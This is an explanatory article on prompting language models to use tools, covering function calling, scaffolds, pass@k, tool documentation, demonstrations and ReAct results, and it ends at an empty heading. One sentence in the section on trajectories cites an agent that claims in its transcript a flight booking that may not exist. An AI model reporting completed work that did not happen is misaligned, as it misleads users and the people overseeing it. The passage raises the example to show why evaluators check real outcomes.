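# Prompting language models to use tools, and whether it changes what they can do

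## How a language model uses tools, and what a prompt can change

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine which token is likely to come next. On its own, the model can only write. It has no clock, calculator or internet connection, and its knowledge ends with its training data. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the resulting limitations: factual errors, no current information, weak arithmetic, and no reliable way to operate other software.

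The usual remedy is a tool, which is any program that a developer lets the model trigger by writing text in an agreed form. It might search the web, run Python code or send an email. As a rough rule, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, a task needs a tool if it has effects outside the conversation or depends on fresh or private data. Translating a paragraph doesn't need one, because the model can do that from training alone.

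A developer who wants a model to use tools can train it further on examples of tool use, which changes its weights. The developer can also leave the weights alone and change the instructions, the tool descriptions, the examples in the prompt, or the program that feeds results back to the model. Prompting, in this broad sense, costs little and works even when a company offers a model only over the internet and gives outsiders no access to its weights. How much prompting can achieve is disputed.

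### One tool call from start to finish

OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, gives a simple example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris. The developer's program builds an input for the model that contains the question and a list of tools. Here the list has one entry, `get_weather`, which gives the tool's name, a plain-language description of what it does, and a schema, a machine-readable specification of the arguments it takes (a location, as text, and perhaps a choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit).

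All of this reaches the model as part of its context, the text it receives as input. OpenAI's software inserts the definitions into the system message, the instructions that come before the user's words. The definitions therefore take up space in the context like any other text, and the developer pays for them by the token.

The model now writes a tool call instead of an answer. The call names `get_weather` and gives "Paris" as the location. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of how people build agents, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress the difference between a call that a model proposes and an action that a program carries out. The program has to parse the call (pick out the name and the arguments), check it, and run the function. It can also refuse, for example because the tool doesn't exist or a person has to approve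 the action first.

Suppose the function returns a temperature of 25 and the unit C. The program adds this result to the context and sends the model the tool list, question, call and result. It has to send everything because the model retains nothing from one request to the next. This time the model writes a sentence for the user, giving the temperature in Paris as 25°C.

The model could instead have written another call. Anthropic describes the process as a loop. Each response includes the reason the model stopped, and as long as that reason is "tool use", the program runs the tools and sends the results back. Any other reason, such as a finished answer, a refusal or a length limit, ends the loop. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers and caps the number of rounds. A coding agent that reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads the error message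 is repeating the same loop many times.

### Calls in free text and native function calls

The program has to recognize tool calls, and early prompting methods had it look for them in ordinary text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which introduces the model as a research assistant with three tools (`search`, `lookup` and `finish`). The prompt asks for a line of reasoning labeled "Thought", then a line labeled "Action" with a tool's name and its arguments in parentheses. The program scans the output for the action line, runs the call and pastes the result back with the label "Observation".

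The model can break the format. If it drops a parenthesis or gets a tool's name slightly wrong, the parser finds no usable call. The program must also stop the model after each action line. Otherwise the model will invent an observation, because that is the most likely text to come next.

Still, free text worked fairly well. In *Tool Learning with Foundation Models*, Qin, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried 18 tools and found that the best models of the time, including ChatGPT, could use tools effectively with simple prompting. Then, on 13 June 2023, OpenAI released function calling as a built-in feature of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As the programmer Willison (2023) described it that day, the developer sends a schema in JSON (a standard text format for structured data), the model returns JSON describing the function to call, and the developer's own code runs the function.

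According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each call from a Claude model now arrives in its own block with a name, an input and a unique identifier. The program uses the identifier to match each result to its call, which matters when a single response contains several calls. Anthropic also says that if a developer is writing pattern-matching code to extract a decision from a model's prose, that decision should have been a tool call.

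With native function calling, the model still produces tokens, which the provider's software turns into a structured call. Native calling differs from prompted tool use mostly in training, since providers teach their models the call format. OpenAI also offers a strict mode that makes the arguments match the schema, but a valid call can still contain the wrong values, such as Paris, Texas, when the user meant Paris, France.

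*Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2025) classes both native calling and the Thought-and-Action style as prompting, because neither requires the developer to train anything. It distinguishes them by the written reasoning that precedes a call in the Thought-and-Action style, which native calls often lack. That difference has weakened, because reasoning models write out their own intermediate thinking, and OpenAI requires developers to send those reasoning items back along with the tool results. Native calling over many turns is now ordinary, and *AISE-Bench* (2026) lists GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini among the flagship models that support it.

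### The model and its scaffold

Everything around the model is called the scaffold, though many writers call it the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the scaffold as what turns a model into an agent by taking in the input, managing the tool calls and returning the results. An agent is therefore a model (the trained network, with its weights fixed) plus a scaffold. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) separates the model from the harness in the same way, and counts prompts, tools, memory and control logic as parts of the harness. An evaluation harness is different software, which hands out test tasks and grades the attempts.

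Guo and colleagues divide the scaffold's work into six jobs. It turns raw signals from the outside world into something the model can read, chooses what goes into the context and when, runs the loop, executes the calls, stores files and notes between steps, and checks the work. Most of these jobs hardly exist in the weather example, because the context holds everything, the loop runs once, and the scaffold doesn't check the temperature it gets back. In a coding agent, each job can require substantial engineering. Checking alone may involve test suites, a sealed-off machine to run code on, and rules about which actions need a person's permission.

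The full record of such an agent's thoughts, tool calls and results during a task is called a trajectory or transcript. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined almost 6,400 transcripts from its recent testing because a transcript can show the pattern of a failure, while an average pass rate shows only how often agents fail. A transcript doesn't prove that the agent succeeded, though. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its transcript by saying the flight is booked. The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

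An agent's score always measures the model and scaffold together, so if the score rises after somebody rewrites the scaffold, people can disagree about what has improved.

### What a prompt changes and what training changes

A little notation makes the disagreement easier to pin down. It comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, the paper that introduced the Thought-and-Action style of prompt. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t and takes an action a_t. The context is everything so far:

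c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

The agent draws its action from a policy, π(a_t | c_t), which is the probability of action a_t given the context c_t. In the weather example, o_1 is the user's question and the tool list, a_1 is the call to `get_weather`, and o_2 is the result. The agent then draws its second action, the sentence about 25C, from π given o_1, a_1 and o_2.

With the weights fixed, π is a fixed function that maps a context to probabilities over what to write next. Training changes this function, while a prompt changes the context it is given.

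Prompting and training are easy to confuse because both can change behaviour a great deal. A hypothetical model might write a valid call 20% of the time when it sees only a bare question, and 90% of the time when an example of a correct call comes first. The weights and π are the same in both cases, and only the input differs, just as squaring gives 4 for 2 and 9 for 3. Training could also raise the rate to 90%, but it would do so on the bare question, by replacing π with a different function.

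*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) writes the case of worked examples out formally. Take the starting description of the task, E_0, and add N example runs F^(1), …, F^(N), each with its own actions and observations. The agent now starts from

E_0′ = E_0 ∪ {F^(1), …, F^(N)}

and everything else in the model of the agent stays as it was. The examples may shift the probabilities of the actions, but only because the probabilities are conditional on the context. Researchers call this in-context learning, a slightly unlucky name, since, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it leaves the model's parameters (its weights) exactly as they were.

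A prompt affects a model only while it is in the context, so a developer has to send it again with each request. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) counts this as a strength too, because changes to a scaffold are quick and reversible and carry no risk of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new training to damage old skills. What a model learns in training is available on every request and takes up no space in the context. Hu and colleagues describe the history of the field largely as a move from prompts that draw tool use out of a frozen model to training that builds it in. They criticize prompting as slow, costly in extra tokens, and unstable on long tasks.

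A scaffold contains code as well as context, and the code also affects what the agent can do. A model asked for 4,817 × 2,963 may well get a digit wrong. With a calculator attached, the model only has to write the call. The calculator returns 14,272,771, the program puts that number in the context, and the model copies it out. The agent now gets the product right, although π is unchanged. Whether the model has become better at multiplication depends on what "ability" means.

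Other changes to a scaffold add no such outside help. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* compared two nearly identical versions of an agent, both using the same model. One version had a short extra instruction that encouraged the agent to stop and report difficulties. The instruction added no new facts about the tasks and no new general-purpose tools. Average scores rose on the ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze benchmarks, while the changes on Terminal-Bench were small and in no consistent direction.

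A common name for that sort of gain is elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Guo and colleagues use the idea to distinguish what prompts can and can't do. In their account, better wording improves how the task reaches the model and how the model uses its existing capabilities, but it doesn't reliably supply missing knowledge or enable the model to keep track of a changing situation or recover from mistakes over a long run. Calling a gain elicitation, however, assumes that the model already had the ability.

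### Counting successes over several attempts

One way to look for an ability that rarely shows is to let the agent try more than once. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can go differently. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

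pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent solves a task 30% of the time, two independent attempts both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so its pass@2 is 0.51. The score is higher only because the agent had two attempts, and its ability is unchanged.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so two agents with the same average pass@1 can gain very different amounts from retries. An agent that solves each task half the time has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@2 of 0.75. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest also has a pass@1 of 0.5, but its pass@2 is still 0.5, and further attempts won't raise it.

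As k grows, pass@k approaches 1 for any task where p is above zero. At p = 0.01, it is about 0.63 after 100 attempts and above 0.99 after 500. Only tasks with p = 0 stay out of reach, and some researchers define these as the tasks beyond a model's capability. They are hard to identify in practice, because a task with p = 0.01 will still go unsolved in 100 attempts more than a third of the time. According to Anthropic, when agents using the strongest models fail a task in all 100 attempts, the task itself is most often broken.

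A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. For two attempts at the task with a 30% success rate, it is 0.09. A company whose agent answers customers will care about pass^k, since each customer gets one attempt. Pass@k suits cases where one success is enough and someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

### The methods and the disputed claim

Methods for prompting a model to use tools fall into roughly three families. With demonstrations, the developer puts worked examples of the task in the context before the model starts ("few-shot" prompting uses several). With ReAct-style feedback, the model alternates written reasoning with tool calls, so each result enters the context before the model produces its next step. With tree-structured reasoning, the scaffold keeps several partial attempts and chooses which to continue, so the agent can abandon a bad attempt and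 go back.

Papers disagree about whether all of these methods leave the model's own ability unchanged, with their success depending on how good the model already is at making function calls. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the frozen model's inherent capabilities and the length of its context window ultimately limit in-context methods, and *ToolACE-DEV* (2025) argues that methods without training rely heavily on what the model can already do. *ReCreate* (2026) argues instead that much of what looks like a limit of the model under one scaffold disappears when the same model runs under another.

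## Tool descriptions and demonstrations in the prompt

A developer can introduce a tool to a model by describing it, showing it in use, or both. In zero-shot prompting, the context contains the user's request and a description of each tool, but no worked examples. In few-shot prompting, the developer adds demonstrations, each pairing a request with the tool calls used to handle it and usually the results of those calls.

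Like the `get_weather` entry, each description has a name, a plain-text explanation and a schema. Anthropic's *Define tools* says that a detailed explanation is by far the most important factor in how well a Claude model uses a tool, and recommends writing at least three or four sentences. The explanation should cover when to use the tool and when not to, what each parameter means, and what information the tool doesn't return. Anthropic's example of a poor explanation is "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The better version adds that the company must trade on a major US exchange, that the price is from the latest trade and in dollars, and that the tool returns nothing else about the company.

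### One tool, described and demonstrated

Suppose an office has a tool called `reserve_room`. Its explanation is only "Reserves a meeting room", and its schema lists three parameters:

- `room_id` (text): the room's identifier
- `date` (text): the date of the booking, as 00/00/0000
- `length` (number): the length of the booking

The office also has `find_room`, which takes a room's name and returns its identifier.

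Suppose a user asks to book the Maple room for an hour and a half on 4 March 2026. The model can easily pick the right tool, but it can't determine whether to write the date as 04/03/2026 or 03/04/2026, or the length as 1.5 or 90. All four combinations fit the schema, so a program that checks only the schema will accept any of them. If the office's software expects the day first, a request for 03/04/2026 will book the room for 3 April with no error message.

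Now the developer puts a demonstration before the request. In it, a user wants the Oak room for half an hour on 25 March 2026. The model calls `find_room` with "Oak" and gets back R-03. It then calls `reserve_room` with R-03, 25/03/2026 and 30, and confirms the booking. The day must come first in the date, because there is no 25th month, and lengths are in minutes, because half an hour became 30. For the Maple room, the model can look up the identifier and then call `reserve_room` with it, 04/03/2026 and 90.

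Besides these conventions, the demonstration shows how to write a call and that `find_room` comes before `reserve_room`. It also gives the model a whole plan (look up, reserve, confirm) to copy with new names and numbers. A better description could have conveyed much of this too. Adding the words "day first" and "in minutes" would have been enough to get the Maple call right. Demonstrations are most useful when the description's writer didn't think to mention something, or when a pattern is easier to show than to explain.

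*Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a November 2025 announcement from Anthropic, describes a tool for filing support tickets. The tool's schema doesn't specify how to write a due date, what a user's identifier looks like, when to include contact details, or how the escalation level relates to the ticket's priority. Anthropic adds three sample calls to the tool's definition. The call for a critical bug includes full contact details and an escalation entry, the one for a feature request identifies only the person reporting it, and the one for a documentation update has only a title.

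In Anthropic's internal tests, examples like these raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. The gain must depend on how much the schemas left unspecified, but Anthropic didn't describe the test tasks or name the model. Each example contains only the arguments of a single call, so a developer who wants to show the order of calls still has to explain it in words or put a full trajectory in the prompt.

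### Teaching a task or identifying it

In the Maple example, the model could already write dates both ways and convert hours to minutes. The demonstration only showed which form the tool required. Researchers have long disagreed about whether demonstrations generally teach a model something new or just indicate which of its existing skills to use.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the demonstrations in a prompt need correct labels. They used six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though they tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets. Each prompt had 16 correctly labeled examples, 16 randomly labeled examples, or no examples. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 in classification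 and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, some models kept over 90% of the gain from having demonstrations, although GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Other changes lowered scores more. Scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points when Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences. They fell by 5 to 16 points when the researchers replaced the labels with random English words and had the model produce the label directly. The demonstrations had mainly shown the model what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

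Later experiments narrowed this conclusion. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated task recognition, in which a model identifies a familiar task from the demonstrations, from task learning, in which it learns a link between inputs and labels that it didn't see in training. Recognition alone gave respectable scores, but only task learning improved with larger models and with more demonstrations.

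*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) used a harsher test, in which every example had the opposite label, so that positive reviews were labeled negative. A model that learns from such examples should do worse than chance when scored against the true labels. This ability emerged with scale, although GPT-3 models fell only to chance. Instruction tuning, which trains models to carry out requests, weakened the ability to follow reversed labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that further training on arbitrary labels restored it.

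Small models still struggled to follow reversed labels in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025). Their answers matched the reversed labels 51.6% and 52.6% of the time on two sets of film reviews, about what guessing between two labels would give. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but any model would score zero because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite.

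A line of work reviewed in *Beyond Prediction* (2026) treats demonstrations as evidence about a hidden task. In symbols, let D be the demonstrations, x the new request, y the output and θ a possible task. Then

P(y | D, x) = Σ_θ P(y | x, θ) · P(θ | D, x)

In the office example, θ is either "day first" or "month first", and a model might start by giving each a probability of 0.5. The demonstration dated 25 March is impossible under "month first", so the probability of "day first" rises to 1. If the date had been 5 May, the demonstration would have contained 05/05/2026, which fits both formats, and the probabilities would have stayed at 0.5.

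*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested this difference directly. A model had to complete pairs, such as a country and its sport or a company and a person linked to it, after seeing two, four or eight demonstrations. Some demonstrations left the link ambiguous and others made it clear, but the test questions came from the same set in both cases. Accuracy on both tasks was higher when the demonstrations made the link clear, and the gap generally grew with the number of demonstrations.

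In the formula, demonstrations change only the weights on the possible tasks. They don't change P(y | x, θ), the model's performance once it has identified the task, so a model that couldn't convert an hour and a half into minutes would still get the Maple booking wrong.

The random-label result probably doesn't carry over to tool calls, though. A model can judge whether a film review is positive without any examples, but it can't have learned in training that this office counts in minutes. Random arguments in the demonstration would have misled it about that. Tool demonstrations therefore supply new information as well as identifying familiar tasks, but the information is about the tool, and using it still depends on skills the model already has.

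### Experiments with documentation and demonstrations

If demonstrations often convey facts about a tool, its documentation might work just as well. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, mostly on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. On math problems with tables, documentation without demonstrations raised accuracy from 84.1% to 92.7%, about the same as documentation with 16 demonstrations. On questions about pairs of images, it raised accuracy from 0% to 63.4%.

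For a harder test, Hsieh and colleagues took 200 commands from Google's cloud software and renamed them so that the model couldn't rely on memory. It had to answer 50 questions, each of which needed at least two commands. The full documentation didn't fit in the prompt, so a simple keyword search picked the most relevant parts for each question. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missing commands.

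| In the prompt | text-davinci-002 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Demonstrations only (best result) | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Documentation only | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.35 (average) | 0.42 to 0.44 |

A few demonstrations can't cover 200 commands, and for the rest the model fell back on conventions from more familiar ones. In one case the correct setting was `--port`, which the demonstrations didn't include, and the model wrote `-P`, as it would for a familiar Linux command. It got the setting right when the prompt included the documentation. The comparison favours documentation because the search fetched pages suited to each question, but a developer with hundreds of tools faces the same imbalance.

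Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, reached a different result with fewer functions and weaker models. Their benchmark, ToolBench (unrelated to another 2023 benchmark of the same name), covers eight tools, from a weather service to a robot arm. Every model had the documentation from the start, except on the robot task. The researchers then added a system prompt with instructions to write only code, three demonstrations similar to the request, or fine-tuning (further training) on examples they generated from templates. The table gives percentage success rates on four of the tools.

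| Model and method | Weather | Home search | Trip booking | Google Sheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B, documentation only | 39.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| with system prompt | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| with three demonstrations | 78.0 | 66.0 | 45.0 | 37.1 |
| with fine-tuning | 100.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 4.3 |
| with all three | 100.0 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4, documentation only | 81.3 | 76.6 | 91.5 | 5.7 |
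| with three demonstrations | 93.0 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 62.9 |

Demonstrations improved scores on all eight tasks for each of the three open models, while the system prompt improved scores on four. Fine-tuning worked best on the simpler tools. On Google Sheets, all three open models scored higher with demonstrations alone than with demonstrations, the system prompt and fine-tuning combined. This may be because the training data had only 118 examples for Sheets, compared with 1,800 for each of the tools in the other three columns.

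Xu and colleagues also sorted the failures on the weather tool and found that the open models failed at every stage of a call. LLaMA chose the wrong function or invented one in 22% of all cases, gave wrong arguments in 32%, and wrote something that wouldn't run in 7%. GPT-4 always chose the right function but gave wrong arguments in 14% of cases. One hand-picked demonstration, with the same goal as the test but different values, raised success rates by up to 45 points.

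Adding demonstrations to the documentation didn't improve results on the cloud commands but improved them greatly on home search. A likely reason is that ten demonstrations covered 12 of the 15 home-search functions. The open models also needed help with the format of a call. GPT-4's large gain on Google Sheets suggests that a strong model can need demonstrations too, if the documentation doesn't explain how to combine functions with other code.

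Since then, providers have trained their models on the call format, and demonstrations now serve only to show conventions and unusual patterns. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* advised developers to add examples only after fully working out the description. The current advice still puts descriptions first but recommends examples for tools with nested or format-sensitive inputs.

### Automatic rewriting of documentation

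Good documentation takes work to write, and several systems use a language model to do it. *EASYTOOL* (2024) uses a model to reduce a tool's manual to a description of the tool's purpose, and then to add the parameters and usage examples. This helps when a manual is too long, but it can't supply information the manual lacks.

DRAFT, a system from 2024, finds facts missing from a tool's documentation by trying the tool out. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes it as a loop in which a model makes trial calls, reviews the documentation against the results, and rewrites it. Each rewrite comes with suggestions for what to try in the next round, and the loop stops separately for each tool once further changes would be redundant. With `reserve_room`, a trial call using 25/03/2026 would succeed and one using 03/25/2026 would fail, so the next version of the documentation could state that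 the day comes first.

*PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar trial and error to write usage examples as well as documentation. The examples go into the prompt and are also used to test whether a new version of the documentation is better, so nobody has to supply correct answers. Fang and colleagues report significant gains for both open and closed models. The approach suits tools that are safe to call repeatedly, which excludes the real `reserve_room` because trial calls would fill the office calendar with bookings.

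*DOCSCHISEL* (2026) starts from failed runs instead. A model examines each failure alongside the current documentation and the correct answer, because the fault may lie outside the documentation. It then plans changes field by field. Each rewrite also refers back to the original text, since repeated rewriting could otherwise drift from what the tool does.

Anthropic's engineers do something similar by pasting transcripts of test runs into Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and asking it to improve the tools. In Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, the resulting tools beat those written by the company's researchers on test tasks not used in the rewriting. Claude Code could change the tools' code as well as their descriptions, so the improvement can't be credited to wording alone. In a smaller case that involved only wording, Claude kept adding "2025" to its web searches,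 which made the results worse, and Anthropic steered it away from this by improving the search tool's description.

### Length, choice and overlap

Descriptions and demonstrations take up space in the context that other text could use. In the cloud-command test, scores rose as the documentation grew to 600 words and fell after that. The test used 2023 models. Newer ones can take in far more text, but tool libraries have grown too. Anthropic counted about 55,000 tokens of definitions for 58 tools from five services, before the user had typed anything. An example with nested inputs takes 100 to 200 tokens, so three of these per tool would add roughly 26,000 more.

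Including fewer tool descriptions in the prompt can also help a model choose the right tool. Anthropic gave its models a search tool that loads tool definitions only when the model looks for them. On tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. Errors fell by about half for Opus 4 and about two-fifths for Opus 4.5.

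The developer also has to choose the demonstrations. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025), drawing on earlier studies, calls this choice the most critical factor in how well in-context learning works. Hsieh and colleagues saw scores vary widely depending on which five or even two demonstrations they used, and had no principled way to choose them. Xu and colleagues automated the choice with a program that retrieved the three examples most similar to the request, from a pool in which nearly every function appeared at least once. Anthropic suggests giving one to five examples per tool, ranging from minimal to fully filled in, but only where the schema leaves the correct usage unclear.

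Choosing similar examples creates a problem for anyone measuring the results, because a demonstration may come close to giving away the answer. The same concern applies to ReAct prompts, whose success depends on examples that resemble the task. Xu and colleagues devised a way to measure the overlap. Take a demonstration e with |e| calls, a test t that needs |t \ e| calls not found in e, and a tool with |D| functions. Imagine turning the demonstration into the answer at random, by flipping a coin to keep or drop each call and then guessing each missing call from the full list. The chance of success is

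p = (1/2)^|e| × (1/|D|)^|t \ e|

and the distance between the two is log(1/p). With ten functions, a demonstration of four calls and a test that needs two others, p is 1/16 × 1/100 = 1/1,600, and the distance is about 7.4. Averaging each test's distance to its nearest demonstration gives a score for the whole task.

The weather tool scores only 2.2. Each test needs one call, and the demonstrations include all nine functions, so a model can often copy the right call and change the arguments. Home search scores 7.3. None of its demonstrations uses the same combination of functions as any test, and three functions appear in no demonstration. LLaMA's rise from 0% to 66% on home search is therefore better evidence that a model can generalize from demonstrations than its rise from 39% to 78% on the weather tool. A low score doesn't make a task easy, however. A simulated web shop with just two functions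 scores 0, yet GPT-4 made no successful purchases there with three demonstrations.

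## ReAct, which alternates written reasoning and tool calls

The demonstrations described so far show the model what tool calls to make. ReAct, short for "Reason + Act", uses demonstrations that also include the reasoning behind those calls. A person solves a few tasks with the tools, writing down their thoughts as they go, and the whole record goes into the prompt. The model then works on a new task in the same format.

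### How a thought changes the context

An agent with context c_t draws its next action from the policy π(a_t | c_t). Call the set of actions it can take in its environment A. Yao and colleagues enlarge this set to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language, or any text the model could write. An action â_t from L is a thought. A thought has no effect on the outside world, so it brings back no result. It only makes the context longer:

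c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t)

The model then draws its next action from the same policy π, with the thought as part of the input. Thoughts and tool calls are both text, but the scaffold runs only the tool calls.

If the model writes one thought before acting, the probability of an action a is

P(a | c_t) = Σ_â π(â | c_t) · π(a | c_t, â)

Suppose a model picks the right call 50% of the time without writing a thought first, 90% of the time after a good thought and 20% of the time after a bad one. If 80% of its thoughts are good, it will be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the time. If only 30% are good, it will be right 41% of the time, which is worse than the 50% it gets without them.

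Yao (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, published code that runs the method on GPT-3. For question answering, it works as follows:

1. The scaffold puts the instructions, six demonstrations and the question into the prompt, and adds the label "Thought 1:".
2. The model writes a thought and an action. The scaffold stops it when it reaches the label "Observation 1:".
3. If the output has no readable action line, the scaffold keeps the thought and asks the model for the action alone.
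4. The scaffold runs the action and adds the thought, action and result to the prompt.
5. The cycle repeats until the model calls `finish`. After seven steps without an answer, the scaffold submits a blank one.

The format is still in use. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes ReAct in the same notation and with the same three example tools. According to IBM's guide to ReAct agents, most of them use the original style of prompt or draw on it, though developers don't strictly need it to build one.

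### One question from start to finish

Yao and colleagues illustrate the method with an example from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The question is which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program the Apple Remote was originally meant to work with. The model has three tools. `search` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with a given name, or five similar names if no such page exists. `lookup` returns the page's next sentence containing a given phrase, and `finish` submits an answer.

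In its first thought, the model plans to look up the Apple Remote and then find the program. It searches for "Apple Remote" and learns that the program is Front Row, a media program for Apple computers. In its second thought, it plans a search for Front Row. Wikipedia has no page under exactly that name, so the tool returns a list of similar ones. The model changes its plan in the third thought and searches for "Front Row (software)". According to that page, either an Apple Remote or the keyboard function keys can control the program. The model draws its conclusion in the fourth thought and calls `finish` with the correct answer, "keyboard function keys".

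The same model got the question wrong with chain-of-thought prompting, in which it reasons in writing without tools, because it relied on false facts from memory. It also failed with a prompt that had tools but no thoughts. According to Yao and colleagues, it made the same searches and received the same results as the ReAct agent, but couldn't combine them into an answer. *ALR$^2$* (2024) reports that a model prompted to collect the relevant facts before reasoning also got the question wrong, answering "Siri Remote".

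### Dense and sparse thoughts

In the HotpotQA prompts, every tool call has a thought before it. These dense thoughts suit short tasks that mostly require reasoning. Other tasks need dozens of routine actions, and a thought before each one would mostly be clutter. For those longer tasks, Yao and colleagues wrote demonstrations with a few thoughts at important points, which they call sparse thoughts, and let the model decide when to write its own.

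In one of the longer tasks, from ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, the agent has to put a clean knife on a countertop. The model first wrote a plan to find a knife, clean it and put it down, then listed likely places to look. It visited 11 places without writing another thought. When it saw a knife, it wrote a thought about taking it, and after taking it, a thought about going to the sink.

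In the published code, a thought in this game is a line that starts with "think:", and the scaffold returns "OK." Each thought uses one of the agent's 49 steps.

### Results on question answering

Yao and colleagues ran their main experiments on PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022 with 540 billion parameters, without changing its weights. Besides HotpotQA, they used FEVER, in which the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or has too little information to decide. They wrote six demonstrations for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, and found that adding more didn't help.

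The researchers made the prompts for the rival methods by deleting parts of these demonstrations. Deleting the thoughts leaves an action-only prompt, called Act. Deleting the actions and results leaves a chain-of-thought prompt, and deleting all three leaves the standard prompt, which has only questions and answers. They also tried self-consistency, which samples 21 chains of thought and takes the most common answer. An answer on HotpotQA counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly.

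| Method | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency (21 samples) | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, then self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best model trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 |

ReAct beat Act by about two points on both benchmarks. It beat chain of thought by 4.6 points on FEVER, where a small detail can decide whether a claim is true. One claim was that *Reign Over Me* was a 2010 film. The ReAct agent looked the film up, found that it came out in 2007 and rejected the claim, while a model using chain of thought accepted it.

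On HotpotQA, however, ReAct did slightly worse than both chain of thought and the standard prompt, which has neither tools nor reasoning. Yao and colleagues deliberately used a weak search tool because they wanted the model to reason about what to look for. The gaps are also small. PaLM with ReAct scored 27.4 in the main comparison but 29.4 on a random sample of 500 HotpotQA questions, and the standard error for a sample of that size is about two points.

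These figures are for the largest PaLM model. On the two smaller ones, ReAct was the worst of the four basic prompting methods, although it became the best after fine-tuning.

### Invented facts and faulty reasoning

Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA trajectories by hand, half from ReAct and half from chain of thought, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They sorted the wrong answers by cause.

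| Cause of wrong answer | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reasoning or facts (hallucination) | 0% | 56% |
| Reasoning error, including repetition | 47% | 16% |
| Search found nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Right answer, but in different words from the reference | 29% | 28% |

ReAct largely replaced hallucinations with reasoning errors. Chain of thought got about 40% of all questions wrong because of hallucination and 11% because of reasoning errors, while ReAct got about 34% wrong because of reasoning errors. Each method had roughly another 20% marked wrong because the scoring required an exact match with the reference answer. In one case the model answered "Psych", the name of a television series, and the reference answer was "Psych is an American detective comedy-drama".

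ReAct's zero for hallucination covers only its wrong answers, and the sample may have been smaller than 50. With exactly 50 wrong answers, every percentage would be an even number, and most of ReAct's aren't. Yao and colleagues also found hallucinated facts or reasoning in 6% of ReAct's correct answers, compared with 14% for chain of thought. In one case, the agent was asked which of two board games came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*. It found a district of Venice for the first and nothing for the second. It then wrote that *About Time* is a 2013 film, concluded that *San Marco* came first, and was marked correct.

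Yao and colleagues attribute the extra reasoning errors to ReAct's rigid format, which leaves the model less freedom in how it reasons. One question named nine members of the cast of *Hairspray* and asked for the middle name of an actress who appeared with them. The agent began searching for the nine people one by one instead of looking up the show.

Relying on search results can also keep the model from using what it already knows. When asked whether Soyuz was part of the American space program, the ReAct agent found no page that mentioned both and answered that it had too little information. With chain of thought, the same model wrote that Soyuz is a Russian spacecraft but still accepted the claim.

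### The repetition loop

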